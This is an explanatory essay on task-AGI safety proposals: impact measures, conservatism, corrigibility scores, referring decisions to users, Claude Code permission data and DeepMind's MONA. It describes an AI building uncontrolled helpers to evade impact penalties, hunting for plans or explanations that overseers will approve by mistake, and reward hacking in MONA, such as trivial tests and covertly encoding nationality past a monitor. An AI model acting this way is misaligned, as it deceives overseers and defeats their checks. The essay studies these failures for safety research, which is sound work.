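| Build a new kind of robot | 0.97 | 2 | No |
| Repaint the car under guard | 0.999 | 40 | Yes |

The developers tell the AI to consider only plans with at least a 0.95 chance of success, and to choose the one with the least impact. This rules out the painter, and the AI builds the robot.

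They then add conservatism by requiring familiar methods. This rules out the robot, so the AI repaints the car under guard, which has 20 times the robot's impact. Conservatism allows every step because people have often bought paint, hired guards and locked garages.

Lowering the threshold to 0.90 makes the painter an allowed option again. An AI restricted to familiar methods then hires the painter, and the impact falls from 40 to 3, but the users have to accept about 8 failures in every 100 cars instead of one in every 1,000. If the AI isn't restricted to familiar methods, lowering the threshold changes nothing, because the robot still has the least impact.

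If the developers also set a firm limit of 5 on impact and kept the threshold at 0.95, no plan would qualify. The painter is familiar and low-impact but not reliable enough. The robot is reliable and low-impact but unfamiliar, and the guarded repainting is reliable and familiar but has too much impact. Dropping any one of the three requirements would allow one plan to qualify.

The AI might resolve the conflict by combining familiar steps. It could hire a painter, check the car, and hire another painter if the first one failed. If the two attempts are independent, this plan succeeds 99.36% of the time with an average impact of 3.24, so it meets the reliability threshold with little impact. The AI could also ask its users to approve the robot. But a second attempt helps only if the AI can detect the first failure and that failure does no lasting harm. For a task such as curing cancer, there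 may be no such plan.

### What a limited AI fails to foresee

Developers can also make an AI safer by limiting its abilities. Yudkowsky regarded mild optimisation as a very general limit of this kind. He thought low impact was partly such a limit too, since a working impact penalty would make the AI avoid larger plans. He also described a proposed limit called behaviorism, which would stop an AGI from modelling minds in any detail that people had not approved.

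An AI that can't model people in detail would find it harder to manipulate them, but also harder to predict how they will react to its plans, and many side effects come from those reactions.

An AI running a drug trial might have to choose between publishing promising early results and holding them back until the trial ends. Publishing has a direct impact of 2, but it causes panic buying that leaves other patients without medicine, which adds 30. Holding the results back requires extra security, with an impact of 4, and annoys a few researchers, which adds 1. An AI that minimises impact will wait if it can model people, because it compares 32 with 5, but it will publish if it can't, because it compares only the direct impacts of 2 and 4.

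Developers could allow the AGI some knowledge of people, such as records of how earlier announcements affected sales. That would help with familiar reactions, but a new kind of treatment might cause reactions that aren't in the records.

Naiff and Goel point out that an AI calculates its impact using its own model of the world, which is bound to be imperfect. As the AI learns more and its model changes, its idea of a large impact may drift from what people mean by one. The AI also has an incentive to alter the model so that it believes its impact is low. Naiff and Goel knew of little research on either problem. A ban on modelling people produces a similar error without any tampering, because the calculation leaves out effects that still occur.

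Restricting an AI's search to a few plans makes it less likely to find a flaw in the impact measure, but also less likely to find the plan that does the least harm. If the impacts of working plans are spread evenly from 0 to 100, the lowest impact among nine plans averages 10, and the lowest among 99 averages 1.

More ability can give an AI better foresight but also make it more dangerous. Arbital's page on low impact gives the example of an AI that becomes able to edit people's brains so that they don't notice the changes it makes. Developers might therefore want to limit what the AI can do while leaving it able to predict. Yudkowsky warned that such limits are hard to draw, because particular abilities often come from a more general one. An AGI wouldn't have separate hand-built modules for thinking about cars and planes that developers could strengthen or weaken as they liked. Similarly,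 the knowledge that lets an AI predict a panic could also help it start one.

### How duplicates and helpers defeat an impact measure

Armstrong noticed that when two AIs share a job, each can measure its own impact as almost zero. Suppose the job changes the world by 100 points, and if either AI stopped, the other would still bring about 98 of them. Each AI would then measure its own impact as 2, although their combined impact is 100.

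A single AI could create this situation for itself by building a backup AI during one job. The backup adds little to the first AI's measured impact if the two together take the same steps the first would have taken alone. On the next job, each counts itself as making almost no difference, because the other would do the job without it. Developers could make the AI count the backup's effect on later jobs as part of its impact. But according to Arbital, an AI that minimises its impact across several jobs might also try to stabilise the weather in advance, or influence its programmers to give it jobs with less impact.

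In *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, Armstrong uses a gridworld to illustrate another loophole he found in attainable utility preservation (AUP), which penalises changes in how well an agent could pursue other goals. A robot earns a reward when any robot reaches a blue button. The penalty depends on how quickly the first robot *could* reach a red button, which stands for a power it shouldn't gain. The robot starts eight squares from the red button and incurs no penalty as long as it comes no closer. The short route to the blue button passes near the red one, so the robot takes a long detour if the penalty is heavy.

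The parts of a second robot are lying nearby. The first robot can assemble them and send the helper along the short route while staying put. The first robot itself is still eight squares from the red button, so it incurs no penalty. It programs the helper before attaching the legs to avoid a penalty during construction.

The trick works only if the first robot gives up control of the helper. If the robot could make the helper go south by ordering it to, it could get the red button pressed in one turn, and the penalty would count this as a gain in power. The penalty therefore gives an AI a reason to build a helper that it can't command, which is the kind its users would least want.

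How much freedom the helper has depends on the baseline. If the baseline is the world in which the first robot stops acting now, that robot can avoid any penalty by doing nothing from then on, whatever the helper does. If the baseline is the world in which the first robot never acted, the helper can go right up to the red button but must not press it. The penalty then no longer prevents gaining a power, only using it, which is a weaker limit.

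Developers could try to count the helper's power as the first robot's, but they would have to define "helper". Armstrong compared a robot programmed to go straight ahead to a boulder rolling down the corridor. It makes little sense to ask what the boulder could have done if it had turned. The first robot may not even need a helper. If it disables its own ability to turn, it can pass the red button without ever becoming able to reach it.

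Some measures are less vulnerable. Relative reachability penalises an agent for losing options, and building an independent helper doesn't restore them. "Twenty billion questions", used with the "never acted" baseline, measures changes in the world whoever makes them. However, Naiff and Goel note that a helper can still increase an agent's power, and a powerful enough agent could do great damage while keeping its own options open.

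*AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020) is more hopeful. It predicts that when resources are limited and the future is uncertain, an agent penalised for losing flexibility should build only helpers that it can easily stop or redirect. This agrees with Armstrong's result for penalties on *lost* ability, since an obedient helper preserves the agent's options. With penalties on *gained* ability, the agent does better with a helper it doesn't control. AUP penalises both, and Armstrong expected a capable agent to satisfy it by building a helper that it only partly controls.

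### Why a lazy AI may build a harder-working one

A mild AI has a different reason to build a helper, which is to save effort. In *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, Armstrong argued that a maximiser's expected score will generally be at least as high as that of a satisficer in the same position. If planning is hard but becoming a maximiser is easy, a satisficer can meet its target by rewriting itself as a maximiser and leaving the work to the new version.

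A reader gave the example of Sally, a satisficer who wants an expected prize of at least 9 paperclips. A game show host tosses a coin. If Sally loses the toss, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she refuses, she gets 10. As a satisficer she would accept the 9, so her expected prize before the toss is 8.5, below her target. A maximiser would refuse the 9 to get 10, so its expected prize would be 9. Sally can therefore meet her target only by becoming a maximiser, or by committing in advance to act like one.

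As another reader objected, a satisficer already above its target has no reason to change. But it has no reason to avoid changing either, so its behaviour depends on how it chooses between acceptable plans. If it builds a separate maximiser, the maximiser may keep optimising after the satisficer has reached its target.

An impact penalty is supposed to stop the AI from building a helper that is a maximiser, but the wrong penalty can encourage the AI to build one. Mildness makes the helper attractive because building it takes little effort, and attainable utility preservation (AUP) can make it attractive because the penalty doesn't count what the helper does afterwards. Conservatism may not prevent this, since people often write software and delegate work. A quantilizer is safer if the people whose actions it samples from rarely build maximisers.

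Arbital suggests counting a helper's optimisation as part of the AI's own, so that a mild AI could build only helpers that are at least as mild. But it is hard to decide what to count, because even a thermostat forces part of the world into a particular state, and an AI that couldn't install one would be of little use. Developers would need a measure of optimisation, which they don't have, to distinguish a thermostat from a dangerous helper.

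### Weighted sums, hard limits and strict priority

Some conflicts between the properties depend on how developers combine them. A weighted sum lets the AI trade one property against another. Hard limits rule out any plan that fails a requirement. Under strict priority, also called lexicographic ordering, the AI compares plans on the most important score first and uses the next score only to break ties.

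The table shows how these rules apply to the painter, the robot and the guarded repainting. The AI can also do nothing, which has no impact and no chance of success.

| Rule | Any method allowed | Familiar methods only |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum: success − 0.01 × impact | Robot | Painter |
| Hard limits: success at least 0.95, impact at most 5 | Robot | No plan |
| Strict priority: least impact, then success | Do nothing | Do nothing |
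| Strict priority: success, then least impact | Guarded repainting | Guarded repainting |
| Mixed: impact at most 5, then success | Robot | Painter |

The weighted sum avoids the guarded repainting even when the AI has to use familiar methods. It chooses the painter at any penalty weight between about 0.002 and 0.31, so developers wouldn't have to set the weight precisely in this case. The mixed rule also chooses the painter. Neither rule makes the painter more reliable, so users who need a 0.95 chance of success still have a conflict.

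An AI that gives strict priority to low impact is useless, because no plan has less impact than doing nothing. Even if the developers forbid it to do nothing, it would prefer a plan with an impact of 2.0000 and a 1% chance of success to one with an impact of 2.0001 and a 99% chance. Mild optimisation was meant to prevent choices based on such tiny differences.

Small risks cause similar trouble. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues for giving some goals strict priority over others. Its example is a robot that may refuse to drive off to fetch a coffee because "don't kill" ranks above obeying the request. Every car journey carries some risk of killing somebody, so if the robot compares probabilities and staying at home is safer, it will never drive anywhere.

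Practical systems therefore allow some slack. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LexiSafe*, trained agents for robotics and driving on recorded data. The agent first learns to minimise its safety cost, C, and then to earn as much reward, R, as it can within a budget, κ:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi[C] \le \kappa$$

The budget κ gives the agent room to be useful. If κ were equal to the lowest achievable cost, the agent could choose only among the safest ways of acting. The second stage also includes a weighted penalty for cost, to preserve what the agent learned in the first. The method therefore combines all three rules. Yang and colleagues report fewer safety violations and better task performance than with methods that treat safety only as a constraint.

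The budget limits only the average harm. An average of 1 could mean a harm of 1 in every run or a harm of 1,000 in one run out of 1,000. Developers of a powerful AI would also need to limit the chance of the worst outcomes.

Skalse et al. (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, proved that several learning methods eventually produce behaviour that follows a strict order of priorities. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) notes that this doesn't guarantee safety while the agent is learning. One alternative is action masking, which removes forbidden actions from the agent's choices, even during learning. But masking requires a way to recognise forbidden actions, which is the original problem when plans are unfamiliar.

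### Nayebi's five scores

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, put low impact above the task and proved that the resulting AI is corrigible under certain assumptions. His AI has five scores, in this order:

1. **Deference:** it gains a point for waiting for a person's approval, and loses one for acting without approval or switching itself off.
2. **Switch access:** it loses points for changing the chance that its off-switch works.
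3. **Truthfulness:** it gains a point if everything it tells people is true, and otherwise loses one.
4. **Low impact:** it loses up to a point for changing its expected results on a set of auxiliary goals, as in AUP.
5. **Task:** it scores between −B and B for how useful it is.

The AI maximises a weighted sum of these scores, with gaps between the weights that make the sum behave like strict priority. For low impact and the task, the condition is

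$$\alpha_4 > \frac{2B}{c}\,\alpha_5$$

where α<sub>4</sub> and α<sub>5</sub> are their weights and c is the smallest impact above zero that the measure can register. If B is 1 and c is 0.01, low impact needs more than 200 times the weight of the task. Weights of 304, 203, 202, 201 and 1 meet all of Nayebi's conditions. Going from the worst task result to the best then gains the AI 2 points, while even the smallest impact costs it 2.01.

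Nayebi's first theorem covers a single round, in which the AI sends a message and then acts, waits for approval or shuts down. He proved that under the best policy, the AI always waits for approval, leaves the off switch alone, tells the truth and has no measured impact. It pursues the task only as far as these constraints allow.

The proof assumes that the AI can always find a truthful message that leads to zero impact, which is a strong assumption for most useful tasks. If a person approves a paint job with an impact of 0.03, the AI loses about 6 points, three times the most it could gain from the task. If a refusal would have less impact, the AI scores higher by getting the person to refuse, for instance by giving a truthful but discouraging account of the fumes. Nayebi added the low-impact score partly because a truthful message can omit crucial information, but here the score gives the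 AI a reason to be selective about what it tells the person.

He also considered an AI that has learned the scores imperfectly. The chance that it acts without approval, lies or has an impact is then at most a constant multiplied by the size of the errors. If the impact score alone can be wrong by up to δ, his formula can't give a limit below 4δ/c, whatever the weights. Raising the weight on low impact doesn't help, because it also magnifies the error. If c is 0.01, a 1% limit on failure requires an impact score accurate to within 0.000025 on a scale from 0 to 1.

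A second difficulty arises when the AI works over many rounds, because a small violation now could bring large rewards later. Nayebi's proof requires the safety margins to exceed anything the AI could gain in future rounds. Suppose the AI multiplies the value of rewards by γ for each round of delay. The weights alone can provide the margins only if γ is below 1/2 and also below

$$\frac{c}{2+c}$$

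With c at 0.01, γ has to be below about 0.005, so the AI must value a reward in the next round at less than half a per cent of the same reward now. It would have little reason to begin a drug search that takes years. Nayebi's alternative is to cap the rewards so that later rounds can't outweigh a violation. The limit on failure also weakens as the job gets longer. With γ at 0.3, the limit contains a factor of 1 for one round and about 73,000 for ten.

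Nayebi assumed that every helper agent the AI creates inherits the same five scores. If attackers could change those scores, no general procedure could determine whether the altered agent would ever misbehave, though people could still check it over a limited number of steps. Mildness and conservatism are not among the five scores. The AI maximises the total of the five, so its search would tend to exploit any flaw in the impact score.

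He also showed that a corrigible AI can do harm, for example if its overseer approves everything. To prove that the AI benefits people even in a single round, he had to assume that the overseer rejects any proposed action expected to turn out worse than shutting down.

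## Referring decisions to people, and what it costs

When every plan that works breaks one of the safety requirements, a task AGI can ask its users which requirement to relax. This was the proponents' most general solution to these conflicts. In the example of the painter and the robot, the users could examine the unfamiliar robot, decide it was harmless, and get a reliable paint job with little impact.

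### Ranking, flagging and asking

Yudkowsky described the parts of the procedure on several pages. Together they work like this:

1. The AI draws up a plan, predicts its effects and lists them in order of size.
2. It flags the large effects and any step unlike those people have approved before.
3. The users approve the plan, change it or reject it.
4. The AI carries out the plan in a way that lets the users stop it at any time with little left behind.

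An impact measure has to do less when it ranks effects for people to review than when it is used to penalise those effects. It doesn't have to distinguish recovering cancer patients from a plague, because people do that when they read the list, and nobody has to choose a penalty weight. According to Arbital's page on low impact, the aim is for users to know about every effect they would intuitively call large. The measure still has to get the sizes roughly right, because users who have time to read only fifty entries will never see a dangerous effect ranked sixtieth. Some physically small changes, such as deleting the only copy of a password, also matter a great deal.

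The AI can also ask what its users meant. Yudkowsky describes an AI trained on photographs of camouflaged tanks and of empty forests. All the tank pictures happen to be from sunny days and all the forest pictures from cloudy ones. The AI might conclude that its users want it to find tanks, sunny days or bright pixels, and bright pixels are by far the simplest explanation. He wanted the AI to notice that several simple concepts fit and to check which one the users intended. The users could settle this by labelling one picture of a tank on a cloudy day, if the AI knew to ask about it.

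### Plans that people can stop halfway

An off-switch isn't enough for the last step. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Abortable plans*, imagines an AI that paints a car with microscopic machines that copy themselves. Switching off the AI might leave the machines running. In an abortable plan, the AI builds the machines so that a single instruction makes all of them, including the copies, destroy themselves. In his list of open problems, Yudkowsky defines an abortable plan as one the AI can turn into a low-impact plan fairly quickly at any time.

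The mechanism would have to be extremely reliable. Suppose there are a billion machines and the instruction fails to reach one in a thousand. The remaining million would become a billion again after only ten doublings.

The definition also relies on a measure of impact, and stopping can itself do harm. Users can abandon a cancer drug with little harm while it is still in the laboratory, but not once a million patients depend on it. Deleting Arbital's fifty uploaded researchers would return the world to nearly its earlier state, but the researchers might reasonably call it murder. An abort button therefore protects users from a mistaken approval only if they notice the mistake while stopping is still harmless.

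### How asking can fail

LessWrong's page *user querying* raises three difficulties. The AI has to recognise everything that might be bad, the user has to tell which of those things are bad, and the AI must not end up seeking out harmful plans that the user will mistake for harmless ones.

Errors of the first two kinds add up. If the AI flags 95% of harmful steps and users recognise 90% of those it flags, about 14.5% of harmful steps still go ahead.

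The third problem can lead even careful users to approve a dangerous plan. Suppose they recognise 90% of dangerous plans, and each time they refuse one, the AI proposes another that is different enough for them to judge it afresh. The chance that they approve a dangerous plan is 65% after ten proposals and 90% after 22. If the AI drops the plans people refuse and keeps searching among dangerous ones, it will eventually reach one they fail to recognise as dangerous, even if it doesn't intend to deceive them.

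In a comment on Yudkowsky's list, Christiano passed on a similar story from the robotics researcher Chelsea Finn about a simple machine that had to put a block in a slot. It placed the block so that it looked to the cameras as if it were in the slot, when it was actually far away. Christiano thought the researchers had fixed this by giving the system data about the positions of the robot's joints. They could do this because they knew where the block really was. Users judging a new drug may have no such independent check.

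Explanations carry a related risk, because an AI could search for whichever explanation is most likely to sway its programmers. Arbital lists avoiding this as an open problem. An AI rewarded for approvals might describe a drug truthfully but begin with the patients the drug cured and leave the side effects until page 40.

### How many questions people would have to answer

A task AGI leaves long-term planning to people. It can build what they ask for, but they have to work out whether building it will make the world better in fifty years.

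Questions during the job also take time. If a project has 10,000 steps and the AI flags 1% of them, users have to answer 100 questions. At ten minutes each, that is about 17 hours, a short delay for a cancer cure. But if each answer requires a month of laboratory tests and users handle the questions one at a time, they add more than eight years to the project.

Christiano expected the burden to be much worse. In comments exchanged with Yudkowsky on Arbital's main page about task-directed AGI, he argued that people need AI advice to make medium- and long-term decisions well. The AIs giving this advice face decisions of their own, which they must also refer to people, so the human effort required could grow exponentially.

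Suppose each decision needs advice from three AIs, and each AI has to refer one decision to people. With five levels of advice, people have to make 364 decisions to settle the first one, and with ten levels they have to make 88,573.

This argument is strong for a society that runs most of its affairs through task AGIs. It is weaker for one car, or for a pivotal act that needs a few hundred decisions, because most of those decisions don't depend on a long chain of other AIs.

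### Christiano's AI that predicts the answers

Christiano's alternative was a "pseudo-genie" version of any task AGI that is safe when people answer its questions. It works the same way, but whenever the original would ask a person, the pseudo-genie asks only with a small probability. Otherwise it predicts the answer and acts as if the person had given it.

If the AI asks 1% of the time, people make about 4 of the 364 decisions, or about 886 of the 88,573. The number still grows exponentially, so asking less often only postpones the problem. The growth stops if the AI can predict a decision without first working through all the decisions beneath it.

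Christiano's weak claim about the safety of this design was that the pseudo-genie fails catastrophically only if it predicts an answer wrongly or the original AI would have failed too. His strong claim was that, as long as the human behaves sensibly, a wrong prediction leads to catastrophe only if it is obviously and badly wrong.

Yudkowsky (2015) mostly accepted the weak claim. He noted that a person asked only the hundredth question hasn't seen the previous 99, and might answer differently. But he doubted that the AIs people ought to build would predict reliably at the most critical moments. Accurate prediction in every case might require examining a programmer's brain molecule by molecule. It might also involve what he called mindcrime (harming conscious beings that exist only inside the AI's simulations), and it would conflict with his own proposal to stop an AI from modelling minds in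 detail.

He had two main objections to the strong claim. The first concerns questions unlike any the AI has seen. He imagined ten barrels that a person can look into but the AI can't. The first nine hold red balls, and each time the person says "red". The AI predicts "red" for the tenth, which holds white balls. That prediction is reasonable given the AI's evidence, but absurd to anyone who can see the balls. So even a good predictor can make mistakes that are obvious to people.

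Yudkowsky's second objection was that small errors can accumulate. Suppose there is a 1% chance in each round of instructions that a person will give some vital warning. An AI that always acts on the most likely answer will never act on the warning, because in every round the person will probably not give it. Yet over 100 rounds, a real person would have a 63% chance of giving it at least once. Asking a real person in 1% of the rounds hardly helps, because over 100 rounds there is only about a 1% chance of asking in a round when they would give the warning. The AI could instead draw each predicted answer at random, in proportion to its probability. This fixes the example if the AI knows that the probability is 1%, but it doesn't help with the tenth barrel.

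Christiano thought most errors of prediction would be harmless. An AI that misjudges what its users want might do something regrettable for a while, but that is very different from using all its intelligence to pursue an alien goal. Avoiding the worst mistakes also doesn't require subtle knowledge of human values. For example, he fully expected that a pseudo-genie would not predict him giving instructions that foreseeably led to his own death.

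Yudkowsky disagreed even about this. He expected a powerful search to find a proposal that a person would approve by mistake and that would kill them. The AI would have predicted the approval correctly, so better predictions would not help. Christiano had thought that an AI could learn to recognise most instructions that people would strongly object to, but he agreed that something might go wrong if the AI chose its plans to get past that test. He thought a design should never let the AI do this. Yudkowsky expected pressure from elsewhere in the system to make it happen anyway.

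This objection also applies to an AI that asks real people every time, since a real person can mistakenly approve a deadly proposal as easily as a simulated one can. So it is an argument against powerful searches for approval, whether the approval comes from real or simulated people. Yudkowsky's barrel example gives a better reason to keep asking real people, because a person who can look inside a barrel has information that the AI lacks.

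The two also disagreed about what people contribute. Christiano argued that a strictly superhuman AI would have no reason to involve people, because it would understand them better than people do each other. Yudkowsky replied that people also contribute their preferences and dispositions, such as a reluctance to give everything away to a blackmailer. An AI could be superhuman at answering well-defined questions and still lack these.

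Yudkowsky preferred an AI that avoids needless effects and reports large ones. Such an AI could make a burrito without predicting what people would think about the long-term effects of AI burrito-making on society. The reporting half of this proposal is more convincing, because an AI that only has to report large effects doesn't need to know which of them people want, which was the part of low impact that nobody could define without referring to values. Christiano's doubt still applies to avoiding needless effects, because "needless" depends on what people consider necessary.

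### What people do with permission requests

Coding agents now frequently refer decisions to people. Claude Code, a program in which Anthropic's model Claude writes and runs software, originally asked for permission before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve.

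Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. Most requests are probably for safe, routine commands, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. But it also reports that 62% of users have at some point turned off the requests or told the program not to ask again about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the requests turned off.

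Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study to find out how many dangerous commands people catch. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Once in each session, an approval request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, though approving it did nothing. The testers refused it in 143 cases, or 13.6%. They refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

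Anthropic gave the same commands to a classifier, an AI system that checks each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's systems. The classifier blocked 937, or 89%. The testers caught only 6 that it missed, so requiring both to approve would have raised the total to 943, or 89.6%. If a job contained three such commands and the checks were independent, the testers would stop all three in about 0.25% of jobs, and the classifier in about 70%.

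The testers were working in a test environment, and might have been more careful with their own files. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety system had flagged for review in May and June 2026. Of these, 6.3% of the sessions in which people approved each action contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those that used the classifier. Users chose between the two methods themselves, so part of this difference may come from differences in the people and projects in each group.

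People look more closely at larger questions. Users reject 39% of the whole plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of single requests. They may reject many plans as a matter of taste, so the figures don't show that people are good at spotting danger in a plan. But the figures do suggest that an AI should ask a few important questions rather than interrupt at every step. It could choose those questions by ranking effects by size.

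The classifier partly supports Christiano, because an automatic judgement can replace most human answers and catch more dangerous actions. It can also return decisions to people when it is stuck, as Claude Code does by asking the user to approve actions again after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Fewer interruptions also make the agent more useful. Among business customers who adopted the new mode, its users completed about 25% more proposed code changes.

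But the classifier assesses whether a command is dangerous rather than predicting what the user would say. A system that perfectly predicted the testers' answers would have approved 86.4% of the dangerous commands. Christiano's strong claim assumed that the human behaves sensibly, and after fifty requests most testers don't. A pseudo-genie would have to predict what its users would say if they were rested, attentive and well informed, and it would have few examples of such answers to learn from.

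The results also don't address Yudkowsky's worry about powerful searches, because the testers' commands were clearly dangerous. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tried attacks designed to get past the classifier, which at first missed 12% of them. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate fell to 7%, including on attacks Anthropic had never seen. Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems.

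### MONA: approving each step during training

People can also give their approval while an AI is being trained, when they have more time to think. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) proposed a way to do this in *MONA*, short for "myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval". In reward hacking, an AI earns a high reward by doing something its designers would not want. MONA is meant to prevent hacks that take several steps to set up.

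Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an action partly for what happens later. At step i, the agent learns to choose the action that maximises

$$r_i + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j>i} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r_j\Big]$$

where r is the reward at each step and γ is the discount for delay. MONA removes the later rewards and adds an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be:

$$r^{I}_i + r^{A}_i$$

Here r<sup>I</sup> is the immediate reward and r<sup>A</sup> is the approval. The agent can still learn long plans, but only those whose steps look useful to the overseer.

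Suppose an agent writes tests for a program and then writes the program. The tests earn 0.9 for being correct, whether they are easy or thorough. The program then earns 1.0 if the tests are easy and 0.6 if they are thorough. Ordinary training favours easy tests because they lead to a total reward of 1.9 rather than 1.5. MONA trains the test-writing step only on the reward for the tests, which is 0.9 either way, so the agent has no reason to make them easy, even though the overseer never noticed the trick.

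Farquhar and colleagues ran this as an experiment with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent tended to repeat one trivial test ten times. When asked to write a program that sorts a list, it wrote one that returned the list unchanged and tested it only on a list that was already sorted. The MONA agent earned less reward in training but lost nothing that the users wanted, since its programs did better on separate, high-quality tests.

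In the second experiment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then accepted or rejected the applicant using only the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while comparing income with expenses did so 70% of the time. A right decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, so the best average score without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

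The ordinary agent scored higher than that. It never mentioned nationality, and an AI monitor found nothing wrong, but it had learned to describe the same finances more negatively when the applicant was English than when she was Welsh. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality made no difference to its decisions. The safety reduced accuracy here, although the designers had wanted to make that trade.

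The third experiment used a small gridworld called Camera Dropbox. The agent is meant to push one box into a hole, after which a camera ends the game. If it first blocks the camera with a box, it can push in two boxes and earn 2 points instead of 1. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives figures from data that DeepMind released. The ordinary agent cheated 91.5% of the time and did the task as intended 7.7% of the time. The MONA agent never cheated and did the task as intended 99.9% of the time, giving up roughly half the points available. In another test, an agent that always cheated at first stopped cheating after MONA training.

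The approval in the gridworld came from a perfect solution to the intended task. When Farquhar and colleagues added random errors to the approval, the agent had to look more steps ahead to do the task well, which also makes cheating more likely. They could still find a setting that worked even with large errors, but they knew what the cheating looked like, and developers of a more capable AI might not.

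MONA can do better than imitation. If the approval accurately reflects how well an expert would do after each action, the agent earns at least as much reward as the expert. But it will not learn strategies whose value nobody can see in advance. The paper's example is "Move 37", which MONA would probably never have learned. DeepMind's program AlphaGo played the move against the Go champion Lee Sedol, and top players first took it for a blunder and later called it brilliant.

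For a cancer cure, this is less restrictive than staying close to familiar treatments. An overseer can approve testing a new compound if there is good reason to think it might work. But the AI could not learn to pick compounds for reasons that only become clear once patients recover. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, because those systems can do only limited harm and preventing it may not be worth the loss of performance.

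Rewarding results would recover some of that performance but can bring back the cheating. In a variant of the loan experiment, a fixed copy of the model decided on the loan, and its score served as approval for the rewritten application. The agent again learned to signal nationality through its tone. The overseer therefore has to judge whether a step seems good without seeing how it turns out, which is hardest for a task nobody has done before.

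MONA also doesn't prevent harm that takes only one step. The agent still has a reason to make the overseer overrate its current action, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge. Each step therefore has to be small enough for people to judge and too small to do unacceptable damage. For a very powerful AI, this could mean that people have to judge a great many very short steps.

Developers would probably have to train another model to give most of those judgements. Heath tried this in Camera Dropbox, using simple classifiers that had learned to recognise intended behaviour and cheating. The best agent never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in DeepMind's version. Longer training might have made it more useful or taught it to cheat, since an agent that can barely push a box into a hole has little chance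 to discover the trick with the camera.
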